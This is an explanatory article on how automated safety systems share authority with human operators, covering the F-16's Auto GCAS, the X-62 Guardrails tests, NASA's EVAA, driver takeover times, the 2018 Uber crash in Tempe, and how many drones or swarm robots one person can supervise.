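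The second rank is about keeping the system switched on. In a psychological study of the system's development and introduction, one pilot said that a single false fly-up, meaning an automatic pull-up with no collision ahead, would probably lead pilots to turn it off. That is only one person's prediction, but the protection a system provides depends on how often it is on as well as how well it works. A system that could prevent 99% of collisions but is on for half of all flights prevents about half of them, while one that could prevent 90% and is always on prevents 90%.

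Pilots can choose between two levels of protection. The "norm" setting has buffers large enough for most flying, while "min" shrinks them for low-level missions, where the usual buffers would trigger needless recoveries. Hobbs and colleagues report that pilots trusted the system more because they could switch it off and because its recovery manoeuvre, rolling level and pulling up, is the one pilots are taught.

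### The 1.5-second criterion

To keep the system from interfering, its designers needed to know when a pilot would think an automatic recovery came too early. They measured this with "time available", which is zero at the last moment when a recovery would just scrape the ground and increases with distance from that point.

In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles, bank angles and load factors (the g-forces on the aircraft). Each pilot started an aggressive recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. After every run, they rated the timing of the recovery, their own anxiety, and how precise and aggressive the manoeuvre was. The researchers used the results to set a criterion of 1.5 seconds. A recovery that starts with less time available counts as nuisance-free, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

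At 400 knots, an aircraft in a 30-degree dive descends about 150 metres in 1.5 seconds. Designers can add no more than that height to the minimum without annoying pilots, and errors in the terrain map and the aircraft's estimated position both reduce this margin.

The criterion also limits what the pilot's interrupt can achieve. A pilot who cancels a correct recovery just as it begins and continues the dive has at most a second and a half to realize the software was right before the same recovery can no longer save the aircraft. The interrupt is more useful against a false alarm, because the aircraft is not about to hit the ground.

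Accounts of the system differ on how much control the pilot keeps. NASA says the system warns the pilot, locks the controls if there is no reaction, and returns full control once the aircraft has cleared the terrain. But the requirements include a way for the pilot to interrupt the manoeuvre. The two accounts can both be right if the system ignores ordinary stick movements during the manoeuvre but lets the pilot deliberately cancel it with a separate control.

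### A rescue in 2016, and the record since

On 5 May 2016, a foreign student pilot training in an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness while turning at nearly 9 g and more than 400 knots. The turn became a dive, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than 10 seconds.

The student's instructor was watching from another aircraft. At 12,500 feet the instructor radioed an order to recover, repeated it more urgently at 11,000, and shouted it at 9,000. At about the time of the third call, Auto GCAS took over, rolled the aircraft level, and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* reports that the pilot later met the engineers and test pilots who had worked on the system.

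This is the strongest kind of case for letting software act without permission, because the aircraft would have crashed if the system had waited for the student or the instructor to approve the recovery. The student had full authority over the aircraft but could not use it, and the instructor, who understood the danger, could only talk.

Auto GCAS entered service on F-16s in the autumn of 2014. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) reports that it has since saved 13 pilots in 12 F-16s, though older official counts are lower. The count of 13 excludes pilots of other aircraft, such as an F-22 pilot in Alaska who reportedly became disoriented while flying on instruments in June 2020. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the F-22 would probably have crashed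 without the software.

Before the system entered service, testers recorded 1,670 automatic fly-ups on 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter units. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says the system can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 ground collisions. The count of rescues cannot confirm that percentage because the count omits crashes that happened while the system was off, inhibited or too late.

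The F-35 received Auto GCAS in 2019. In November 2025 the US Navy invited bids for software to support it on the F/A-18E/F and EA-18G, as AIAA's *U.S. Navy Installing Automatic Ground Control Avoidance System* (2025) reports. By September 2026 the Navy was preparing to install it, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

### What carries over when nobody is on board

All of these rescues involved crewed aircraft. The design still matters for unmanned aircraft because Auto GCAS, like other run-time monitors, works the same way whether a person or a computer is flying.

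The manoeuvre needs more adaptation than the monitor does. A fighter can pull up steeply enough to clear most obstacles, but a small drone or a cargo aircraft may have to turn away. Versions for such aircraft check three or more escape manoeuvres, and one common rule is to wait until only one remains and start it just before it becomes impossible. For example, a drone in a canyon may already be too close to climb over the wall ahead or to turn right, but still able to turn left. The operator keeps control until the left turn is about to become impossible, and then the software makes the turn.

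The balance of authority between the operator and the safety system changes when the pilot is not on board. A pilot on board can feel the aircraft move, look out of the window and cancel an automatic recovery without radio delay. A remote operator has a camera picture, and their command to cancel it arrives late, so they are less likely to be right and less able to act in time. Both differences favour giving the safety system more authority. However, "do no harm" also means something different when there is no pilot to injure. Designers would never let a crewed fighter crash to spare another aircraft, but letting a drone crash for that reason may be the right choice.

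NASA has tried a more cooperative arrangement on small drones. Ancel (2022) describes software, independent of the autopilot, that assesses several classes of risk during the flight. If the risk rises or the software predicts a violation, it selects a contingency and can change the autopilot's mode. It also notifies the remote pilot of what it has detected and which action it has selected. In the flight tests that Ancel (2024) reports, either the software or the pilot could carry out a contingency. The notification is useful even when the pilot has no time to veto the action, because a pilot who doesn't know why the drone has turned may well try to turn it back.

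### Blending the two commands

Auto GCAS gives the controls to one party at a time, whereas a system called Guardrails mixes commands from both. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to try out autonomous flight software. An AI can fly the X-62, but a human pilot gave the commands in these tests.

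The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn, to the left or right depending on which was shorter. Many times during the flight, the software simulated this turn from the aircraft's current state and found the smallest margin $h$ that the aircraft would have from any limit along the way. It then combined the pilot's command with the backup command:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h)}$$

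The number $\lambda$ is the backup controller's share of authority. Far from any limit, $h$ is large, $\lambda$ is close to 0 and the pilot's command passes through almost unchanged. At the edge of the safe set, $h$ is 0 and $\lambda$ is 1, so only the backup command remains. The constant $\beta$ determines how close to the limit the handover happens.

Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and $h$ is a margin in seconds. The pilot wants to roll towards a geofence at 20 degrees a second, and the backup controller would roll away from it at 10 degrees a second.

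- With a margin of 2 seconds, $\lambda = e^{-2} \approx 0.14$. The aircraft receives a command to roll towards the fence at about 16 degrees a second, so the pilot is still largely in control.
- With a margin of half a second, $\lambda = e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$. The command is still towards the fence, but at less than 2 degrees a second.

The two commands cancel when $\lambda$ reaches two-thirds, at a margin of about 0.4 seconds. If the pilot pushes twice as hard, at 40 degrees a second, they cancel at about 0.2 seconds. Pushing harder therefore moves the balance closer to the limit, but the pilot cannot push past the limit, because the pilot's share falls to zero there.

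This method needs less computation than an optimising filter, since the software doesn't have to solve an optimisation problem or work out how $h$ changes with every variable. However, $\lambda$ depends only on the aircraft's state, so near a limit the blend dilutes safe and reckless commands in the same proportion until the margin grows again. An optimising filter leaves a safe command unchanged even near a limit.

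### Pilots attack the limits

The team flew 14 test points on five flights from Edwards Air Force Base in California between 9 and 20 September 2024. The pilot tried to break the limits, which is a harder test than ordinary flying and closer to what a faulty learned controller might do. Singletary and colleagues report that the system completed all 14 test points, although the measurements show some small violations.

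The violations came in the load-factor tests, where the limits were 0.2 and 4 g and the pilot pulled hard on the stick to demand much more. The software kept every command within the limits, but the measured load factor overshot them by fractions of a g. The team's model treated the aircraft's response as a simple lag, but the real response was more complicated. They could have set the command limit a little lower to leave room for the overshoot, or used a better model.

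In the altitude test, the aircraft had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. The pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and later dive through the floor, but the aircraft stayed within both limits. Throughout the test, $\lambda$ remained below 1, so the pilot always had some control. When the pilot pitched away from the ceiling, $\lambda$ quickly fell towards zero.

But the aircraft bobbed gently up and down while the pilot kept pushing against a limit. As it approached the limit, the backup controller gained authority and pushed it away, which restored the pilot's authority, and the pilot pushed it back. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the motion by making $\lambda$ rise more steeply or by choosing a more forceful backup manoeuvre, but they did neither because they gave high priority to keeping adequate pilot authority near the boundary. That is reasonable with a test pilot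 on board. There is much less reason to accept oscillations to preserve the primary controller's influence on a drone controlled by a neural network.

The pilot had far less control in the geofence tests than at the altitude limits, although the same formula divided authority in both. The aircraft flew straight at the boundary, and Guardrails banked it until it was flying alongside. The pilot then commanded hard rolls towards the forbidden side for about 25 seconds. The aircraft hardly rolled, because $\lambda$ was close to 1 and the pilot had almost no authority.

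Later tests combined the limits. In one, the pilot turned hard towards the fence with the nose down, so the aircraft approached both the fence and the altitude floor. When the pilot then pulled up sharply, the software allowed the climb but limited the commanded load factor to 4 g. In another, the pilot repeatedly tried to break the limits for 10 minutes, and the aircraft stayed inside the fence and above the floor.

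One combined run ended when the pilot took over and disengaged Guardrails. The safety system could override the pilot's individual commands, but the pilot could still switch the system off. A test aircraft needs this arrangement because the software being tested may itself be the hazard. Because the pilot had this option, the tests don't show how a pilot would fare without it.

The tests used one aircraft, a simplified model that ignored wind, and limits in open sky, where a small violation did no damage. Guardrails also did not control airspeed, and the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests. The researchers suggest adding limits on pitch and on the angle between the wings and the airflow. In earlier outdoor tests, the method also stopped a remotely piloted quadcopter flying at more than 100 kilometres an hour before it reached a virtual wall.

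### Ranking lives, property and the mission

Guardrails combined several limits by using whichever margin was smallest. This works when one manoeuvre can satisfy all the limits. When no manoeuvre can, the method doesn't show which limit to sacrifice, because it treats a one-second margin from a hillside the same as a one-second margin from an airliner.

The rules in NASA's Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA) put human safety first, then avoiding property damage, then completing the mission. According to NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software*, the software is mainly for aircraft without pilots, and in some circumstances it may allow a drone to be destroyed to avoid a piloted aircraft.

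EVAA has a separate monitor for each danger, such as terrain, other aircraft and airspace boundaries. Skoog explained the procedure in the Aviation Week podcast *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021). Each monitor estimates what will happen if it does not get control of the aircraft, and uses a table of "rules of behavior" to turn that outcome into a score. A central function called the Moral Compass gives control to the monitor with the highest score. The function does no moral reasoning, and its choice is predictable and easy to test because it depends only on the scores.

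Suppose an unmanned cargo aircraft is flying along a valley when a light aeroplane appears ahead, and the only turn that avoids a collision leads into a hillside. The rules might assign 1,000 points to a probable death, 50 to the loss of the cargo aircraft, 5 to crossing an airspace boundary and 1 to a late delivery. The air-collision monitor reports 1,000 and the terrain monitor reports 50, so the air-collision monitor gets control and the cargo aircraft may hit the hill.

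This result is right only if the hillside is empty. A slide in Skoog's *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration* labels air collisions "loss of life" and ground collisions "loss of property". But a ground collision can also kill people if there are hikers on the hill or passengers on the aircraft. The terrain monitor therefore needs data on who is below and on board before it can calculate a sensible score.

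Skoog describes the Moral Compass as selecting purely by consequence, but NASA later described it as weighing the odds of safety. The difference matters if there is a 1% chance of hitting the aeroplane and a 99% chance of hitting the hill. Ranking by consequence alone still puts avoiding the aeroplane first. Multiplying each score by its probability gives 10 points for the aeroplane and about 50 for the hill, so avoiding the hill comes first. Some people would still choose to crash the drone, and they could express this by giving a death a much higher score.

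### What NASA and its successors have tested

The first version of EVAA began flying on a small drone in May 2017. It had a ground monitor, a geofence monitor, and software that followed waypoints. The researchers used a no-fly zone and a 600-foot obstacle to create conflicts between them, and Skoog lists resolving these conflicts among the flight-test accomplishments.

NASA planned to test the second version on the HQ-90, a drone that weighs a little over 100 pounds, takes off vertically and then flies like an aeroplane. In the first of four stages, the software would only read the sensors. In the second, a person would throw a switch to start individual avoidance manoeuvres, so that the team could measure how much space each one needed. In the third, the software would avoid terrain and other aircraft automatically. The fourth would add the remaining monitors, including one for forced landings.

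The pandemic stopped the flight tests, and the team turned to simulators. According to NASA, the simulated aircraft avoided mid-air collisions at a rate far above the standards then being considered for small drones. The forced-landing function was as safe as or safer than a human pilot with the aircraft in sight, at least in rural and wilderness areas. NASA's summary doesn't give collision rates or the number of runs, so the size of the improvement is unclear. *Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity* (2021), a report on the project, also says in its abstract that EVAA could resolve several simultaneous hazards by priority.

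Flight tests of a related system followed in 2025. Skoog's company, Level 5 Autonomy Labs, worked with the defence company Shield AI on a set of monitors for Hivemind, Shield AI's autonomous flight software. In August they tested the ground-collision monitor on a remote-control aircraft. *Resilient Shield* (Logan, 2025) reports that Hivemind planned routes into simulated terrain and the monitor intervened to prevent the impact. In November they used a larger aircraft and created a conflict between air traffic on its right and terrain. The aircraft turned left and climbed, avoiding both.

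Logan works for Shield AI and gives no failure rates, but the August test shows a monitor taking over from autonomous software in flight, which neither the F-16 rescues nor the X-62 tests showed. The November conflict was easier than the one in the valley because a single manoeuvre solved both problems, so nobody had to decide which hazard mattered more.

### Who writes the ranking?

Skoog emphasised that the scores would come from outside EVAA, from a regulator or whoever has authority over the place where the aircraft flies. They could change during a flight. In an example from the podcast, a delivery drone crosses open country in Oklahoma under one set of rules and loads another, with local provisions on noise and privacy, when it reaches Tulsa.

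This arrangement moves human authority from the operator to the people who write the rules. Unlike an operator in an emergency, they have time to consult others and think about unusual cases, but they are not there when the emergency happens. Anyone who can change the scores in flight also outranks the operator, so the aircraft has to check the source of a new rule at least as carefully as the source of a command to turn.

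For the survey drone, this kind of ranking would put a collision with a crewed helicopter far above crossing a geofence. If the drone had a receiver for the helicopter's position signals, its air-collision monitor would report the higher score and the drone could cross the road. Without a receiver, no monitor would detect the helicopter, and the drone would stay inside the fence, in the helicopter's path. The designers could add an emergency button that lets the operator displace the geofence for ten seconds, but they would have to accept the risk that a confused operator presses it.

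## Can a person intervene in time, and over how many vehicles?

An emergency button helps the survey drone only if the operator presses it before the helicopter arrives. An operator who learns of the danger too late, or is busy with another drone, has the authority to intervene but cannot do so in time. Engineers therefore need to estimate how long an intervention takes and how often each vehicle will need one.

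### Adding the human delay to the stopping distance

During an intervention, the operator notices that something is wrong, works out what it means, decides what to do and sends a command, and then the vehicle responds. It keeps moving all the while. If $\tau$ is the total delay before the brakes take hold, the stopping distance becomes

$$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

The truck that was heading for a wall at 20 metres a second, with brakes that slow it by 4 m/s², needs 50 metres to stop once it starts braking. A delay of 1.5 seconds before braking raises the total to 80 metres, and a delay of 5 seconds raises it to 150. With the 5-second delay, the truck covers two-thirds of the distance before it starts to slow, so halving the delay would save 50 metres, while doubling the braking force would save 25.

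Researchers seldom time the five steps separately. Most studies of drivers measure takeover time, which combines noticing, understanding and deciding. It runs from the car's request to take over until the driver's first deliberate action, commonly defined as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on the subject and cites evidence that the time drivers need to get their hands and feet ready changes little between situations. Most of the variation in takeover time must then come from understanding and deciding.

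Understanding a situation can take far longer than a few seconds. Bainbridge (1983) notes in *Ironies of Automation* that some industrial plant operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. There is no upper limit on how long an operator can take to notice a problem if they are looking elsewhere and no alarm sounds.

The link delays both the picture sent to a remote operator and the command sent back to the truck, while a driver in the seat has neither delay. If each delay is half a second, the truck travels another 20 metres.

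The last step, the vehicle's response, also takes time. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) studied drivers on real roads who took over from systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. When drivers braked for a vehicle ahead, the average time to collision kept falling for about 1.2 seconds after the system disengaged.

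### Which hazards must the vehicle handle itself?

The formula also works in reverse. If a hazard becomes visible at distance $D$, the longest delay that still allows a stop is $(D - v^2/2a)/v$. For the truck at 20 metres a second:

| Hazard | Distance when it becomes visible | Longest delay that allows a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Child running out between parked vans | 40 m | None: the truck cannot stop in time |
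| Pedestrian stepping off the kerb | 60 m | 0.5 seconds |
| Broken-down lorry round a bend | 110 m | 3 seconds |
| Flooded road that another driver has reported | 2 km | 97.5 seconds |

The onboard software has to handle the child and the pedestrian, although it can only reduce the speed at which the vehicle hits the child. A remote operator can handle the flood, and may do so better than the software by phoning someone who knows the road. The lorry is the dangerous case for a designer because three seconds is long enough for many people in a test but too short for the slower ones.

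Bainbridge made the same distinction for industrial plants. Manual shutdown is acceptable if the process can be left for several minutes while the operator works out what has happened. Failures that develop within a few seconds require a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. When failures develop at an intermediate speed, operators can sometimes gain time with a response they have practised until it takes almost no thought.

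Designers can also limit the vehicle's speed. If a remote operator needs 5 seconds to intervene and the truck's cameras have a range of only 80 metres, the truck can drive at about 12 metres a second and still stop for whatever the operator sees. At 20 metres a second, it would need software that can stop it without the operator.

### What takeover studies have measured

Liang and colleagues cite an analysis by Zhang and others of 520 published takeover measurements. The mean takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At the overall mean, the truck's stopping distance is 104 metres.

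Traffic and distraction account for some of the spread. In an experiment by Körber and others, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds on average to intervene in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic, or 3.66 seconds in heavy traffic while talking on the phone. Li and others gave drivers something to read and a less urgent situation. Younger drivers took 3.61 seconds and older ones 4.33, although Körber's group had found no significant difference between ages.

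Drivers may respond faster in real cars. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four vehicle manufacturers reported. That is less than half the average from the literature, perhaps because people testing an automated car on a public road expect to intervene. It would be risky to assume that a customer who has been watching a film would respond as quickly.

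Averages are a poor basis for a safety limit because some people respond much more slowly than average. Wang and Zhou cite an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton in which takeovers without urgency took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At the slow end of that range, the truck would need 564 metres. The 10 seconds that UN Regulation No. 157 normally allows before an automatic stop would cover most of the measured times, but not all.

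Liang and colleagues found that giving drivers more time than they need to take over improves outcomes up to a point, but too much extra time makes them worse. Drivers with too little time tend to overreact, while those who receive a request long before they can see any reason for it may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. The reviewers propose that the car predict each driver's takeover time and add a buffer, but the car fails to predict the slowness of the drivers who most need extra time.

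The danger can also continue after a driver's quick first action. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 models of car, and analysed 6,206 in which the driver was simply keeping to a lane or following another vehicle. Nearly two-thirds of the drivers who braked or steered began before the system disengaged. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the handover than in the five seconds before it.

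A designer cannot assume that the danger has passed once the driver takes over. If the car's collision-avoidance software switches off when the driver touches the brake, it does so shortly before the most dangerous second. The handover itself may not have made things worse, since drivers often take over because a gap is closing, and the gap might have closed further with the system still on.

### The job that automation leaves behind

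The people in these studies had usually been driving, or watching the road, a short time before. Bainbridge was concerned with what happens to operators after months or years of supervising a machine that works.

Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including taking over when the automation fails. Something else is usually wrong at that point too, so the operator needs more skill than normal, but manual skill fades without practice. Bainbridge describes how an experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting smoothly with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it oscillate. An expert who has only monitored the plant for a long time may perform like the beginner. It is then hard to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from the operator's clumsy correction.

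Operators can lose knowledge in the same way, and some never gain it. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack those skills. Drone operators face a similar change. Someone who flew model aircraft for ten years before supervising a fleet can probably land a drone with a failing motor, but someone hired to watch a map may never have landed any drone.

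Monitoring is also hard to sustain. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments that Mackworth published in 1950 as evidence that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can signal a problem, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, since people can copy numbers without taking them in. Later experiments, including some on simulated industrial systems, found that people are worse at detecting failures in automation that rarely fails.

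Better software can therefore make the operators who back it up less effective. Suppose a fleet's software fails 100 times a year and its operators prevent an accident 95 times, leaving five accidents. An update cuts the failures to ten a year, so the operators now see very few. If they prevent an accident in seven of the ten cases, there are three accidents and the fleet is safer. If they do so in only four, there are six accidents, and the fleet is more dangerous than before even though its software fails a tenth as often.

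Bainbridge's remedies were a short period of manual control in every shift or, where that is impractical, regular practice on a simulator. A simulator cannot include faults that nobody has thought of, so the training has to teach general strategies. The systems that least often need human help may need the most spending on training.

Frizell and Weir (2024), in *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, apply the argument to warships with small crews. A handover in a car can be planned for the end of a motorway, but a warship may need one without warning because a missile has hit it. The person who takes over may have been doing another job, and may first have to find out which system needs help. Frizell and Weir advise designers to avoid, where possible, systems that normally run themselves but depend on a person stepping in.

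That advice can be taken too far. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to Bainbridge's paper, objects to treating variation in human performance as a fault to eliminate. Few of the usual safety measures would work without people's ability to adapt. The operator adapted in this way by noticing the helicopter. The practical difficulty is keeping that person informed and practised enough to be useful.

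### A human backup with no time left

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Experimental software was driving the car, a modified Volvo, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's data and video, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

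| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards a phone |
| 5.6 | The radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a bend, 74 metres from the point of impact |
| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
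| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles an hour (63 km/h). The operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software had tracked the pedestrian for more than four seconds without identifying the danger. It kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and discarded the record of her movement each time, so it could not detect that she was crossing. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

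When the car did recognise the emergency, it was designed to rely on the operator to act. Uber had added the one-second suppression because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The pause was meant to give the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over, but the car didn't signal that the pause had begun. If the car still couldn't avoid a collision afterwards without exceeding the software's braking limits, it would sound an alert and slow gently, even though harder braking could have reduced the force of the impact.

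No one can respond to an alert that sounds 0.2 seconds before impact. Earlier in the same trip, the car had sounded an alert because the software was about to disengage, and the operator took control 3 seconds later, which is close to the average in takeover studies. This suggests that the operator could respond to a warning, but the design relied on the operator to see the emergency without one.

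An attentive operator could probably have intervened in time. The NTSB found that a driver watching the road would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond. Hard braking within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend would have stopped the car short of her. The stopping formula, which assumes full braking from the first instant, gives a deadline of about 2.7 seconds. Many of the drivers in the takeover studies would have missed the 1.9-second deadline, but a driver who is already watching does not have to put down a book first, and even late braking would have reduced the impact speed.

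The operator was streaming a television programme and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds. The NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It also called prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people pay less attention to a system because it seldom fails. The operator had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode.

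Choosing to watch a programme is different from losing concentration after half an hour at a dull screen, but Uber had removed other protections that might have caught either failure. About five months earlier, it had cut the crew from two operators to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the video. Uber also switched off the Volvo's emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In simulations Volvo ran afterwards, assuming ideal sensors, that braking system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three.

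Uber restarted testing in December 2018 with two operators, a camera system that alerted the driver and a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds, and a four-hour limit on time in the driver's seat. It left Volvo's emergency braking on and allowed its own software to brake even when braking could only make a collision less severe. The braking changes matter most for the calculation above because they made the machine, rather than the person, responsible for responding to a hazard within about a second.

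### Fan-out: how many vehicles can one person serve?

The Uber operator had one vehicle to watch. Many companies want one operator to supervise several, which US rules for small drones currently allow only with a waiver. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed ways to measure how much of a person's attention a robot takes up. Neglect time is how long it can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to get it going again. The number of robots one person can operate at once is called fan-out:

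$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}} + 1$$

Suppose each survey drone can fly for 60 seconds before it needs help, and the operator takes 15 seconds to help it. While the first drone flies alone, the operator can help four others and return to the first just as it needs help again. The fan-out is 60 ÷ 15 + 1 = 5.

Both times are easy to misjudge. If the operator needs 10 seconds to remember what each drone was doing before giving the 15 seconds of help, the interaction time is 25 seconds and the fan-out falls to 3.4, or three whole drones. A drone may also be able to fly for 60 seconds in a place where it is unsafe to leave it unwatched for more than 20. Using 20 seconds as the neglect time gives a fan-out of 2.3. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, relate fan-out to activity time, the time a robot keeps working effectively, and describe how to measure it. Activity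 time may be quite different from the time a person can safely ignore the robot.

### When several vehicles call at once

The calculation assumes that the drones need help one at a time, but they may all need it at once. If a gust front crosses the field and all five drones need instructions at the same moment, the operator reaches the last one after a minute. That minute is part of $\tau$. At 20 metres a second, the last drone would travel 1.2 kilometres before the operator looked at it.

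Drones can also need attention at the same time without a shared cause. Each drone in the example needs attention for 15 seconds in every 75, or a fifth of the time. If these needs arise independently, at least two of the five drones need attention at once 26% of the time, compared with 10% for three drones and 4% for two. These figures ignore the extra waiting that a queue causes. An operator with a fan-out of five is therefore fully occupied and often late.

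Whether a queue is acceptable depends on what a drone does while it waits. A queue only delays a drone that is hovering safely over a field, but an aeroplane joining the traffic at a small airfield may be unable to wait even a minute. Designers can give urgent requests priority, but the vehicle must then detect that its problem is urgent, and the Uber software detected its emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

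Whetten, Goodrich and Guo studied teams of operators supervising independent robots, in an experiment and a simulation. The simulation suggested that operators may be more effective when they work below their maximum capacity. The survey company might therefore give each operator three drones, accepting some idle time in exchange for a faster response.

### One commander and a hundred robots

DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, tried to raise these numbers by changing what the operator has to do. Its Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) programme developed software that lets a group of unmanned aircraft divide tasks among themselves, so one mission commander can direct the whole group. In flight tests, the aircraft shared information and adapted to unexpected threats with few human commands. These tests are good evidence that cooperation between vehicles can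 lengthen neglect time, but they provide little evidence of how busy a commander would be when things go wrong, or how quickly they could stop one particular aircraft.

A later programme, OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET), did measure the human operators. Its teams sent swarms of small ground robots and drones into mock towns that the US Army uses for training. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, report on their team's two swarm commanders in the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Each commander worked alone during a shift, wearing a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town.

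The commander assigned tasks, typically surveying a building, instead of steering the robots. Software picked suitable robots nearby, planned their routes and replaced drones whose batteries ran low. The commander heard a spoken message when a task had failed. In terms of fan-out, the commander was handling a modest number of tasks, each of which might involve many robots. If 100 robots work in five groups of 20 and each group behaves like one of the survey drones above, then by the same formula one person could direct all of them.

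Adams and colleagues continuously estimated the commanders' workload from measurements of physical, mental, spoken and auditory effort and a model of visual effort. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 3.2% were in the overload range, or about two minutes an hour if the estimates were evenly spaced. The commanders still completed their missions, and the researchers answer yes, without qualification, to the question in their title.

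The answer is yes for supervising a mission. However, two trained commanders are a very small sample, and a two-minute overload matters more if it happens when something has gone wrong. The conditions were also favorable. The robots cost between about $750 and $3,900 each, printed tags stood in for enemies and civilians, and the commanders had fast, reliable links to the site, although individual robots sometimes lost contact. A commander could accept losing a robot, but somebody responsible for 100 delivery drones over a city, a use that Adams discusses in Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, could not accept a drone falling into a playground.

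The commander was one of several people involved. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), from the same programme, describes a human team with five roles: commander, swarm operator, swarm health engineer, field operations officer and field support. In this team, the commander set the objectives but did not command the robots directly. A ratio of one person to 100 robots therefore depends on which team members are counted.

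Another OFFSET project further reduced the human's part. *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) describes a system in which the user marks areas of interest on a tablet and the robots spread their time over the map accordingly, without individual instructions. This should free the user for other work, but the researchers had not yet tested how much mental effort it takes.

### Permission as a token

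Each human decision matters more when commands go to whole groups, because one mistaken order now moves 20 robots. Several designs from 2026 therefore require a person's approval at fixed points.

Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi (2026), in *Sensor-Driven Mission Synthesis for UAV/UGV Swarms*, build an authorisation requirement into the logic that starts a mission. They use a Petri net, a model of a process in which a step can run only when all the tokens it needs are present. In their coastal surveillance example, radar, radio and sound detections become tokens with labels such as "PossibleUAV". Each token records its source, its confidence and how long it remains valid. A mission can start only when there is enough evidence from the same period and an authorisation token is present.

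A mission therefore does not start if the operator does nothing, and the record shows which evidence and authorisation started each mission. The expiry times also prevent the swarm from acting on an approval combined with an hour-old radar contact. But they put the operator under pressure. If the radar token is valid for 30 seconds and the operator needs 40 to study it, the operator loses the chance to act. After this has happened twice, an operator may well start approving missions before studying the evidence.

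Borghoff and colleagues allow the authorisation to come from a policy instead of a person, so a swarm could launch under a rule somebody wrote months before. That may be sensible for sending a drone to look at an unidentified boat. The logs should record whether a person or a rule gave each approval, because otherwise the owner may believe that people are making decisions that no person saw.

Borghoff and colleagues use separate analogue circuits on each vehicle, rather than authorisation, to prevent crashes. These circuits can limit or block dangerous motor commands even if the mission software has approved them. This division fits the intervention-time calculation because people decide whether a mission should start, while hardware reacts within fractions of a second, faster than a person can.

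### Previewing a language model's plan

*Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* (Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that lets an operator command drones in ordinary language, for search and rescue or for monitoring sites such as power plants. Five language-model agents share the work. If the operator asks for a drone at the main building, one agent breaks the request into steps, another finds the building on a map, and a third chooses a drone and prepares the command. The operator sees the proposed action and must confirm it before conventional software plans the flight and carries it out.

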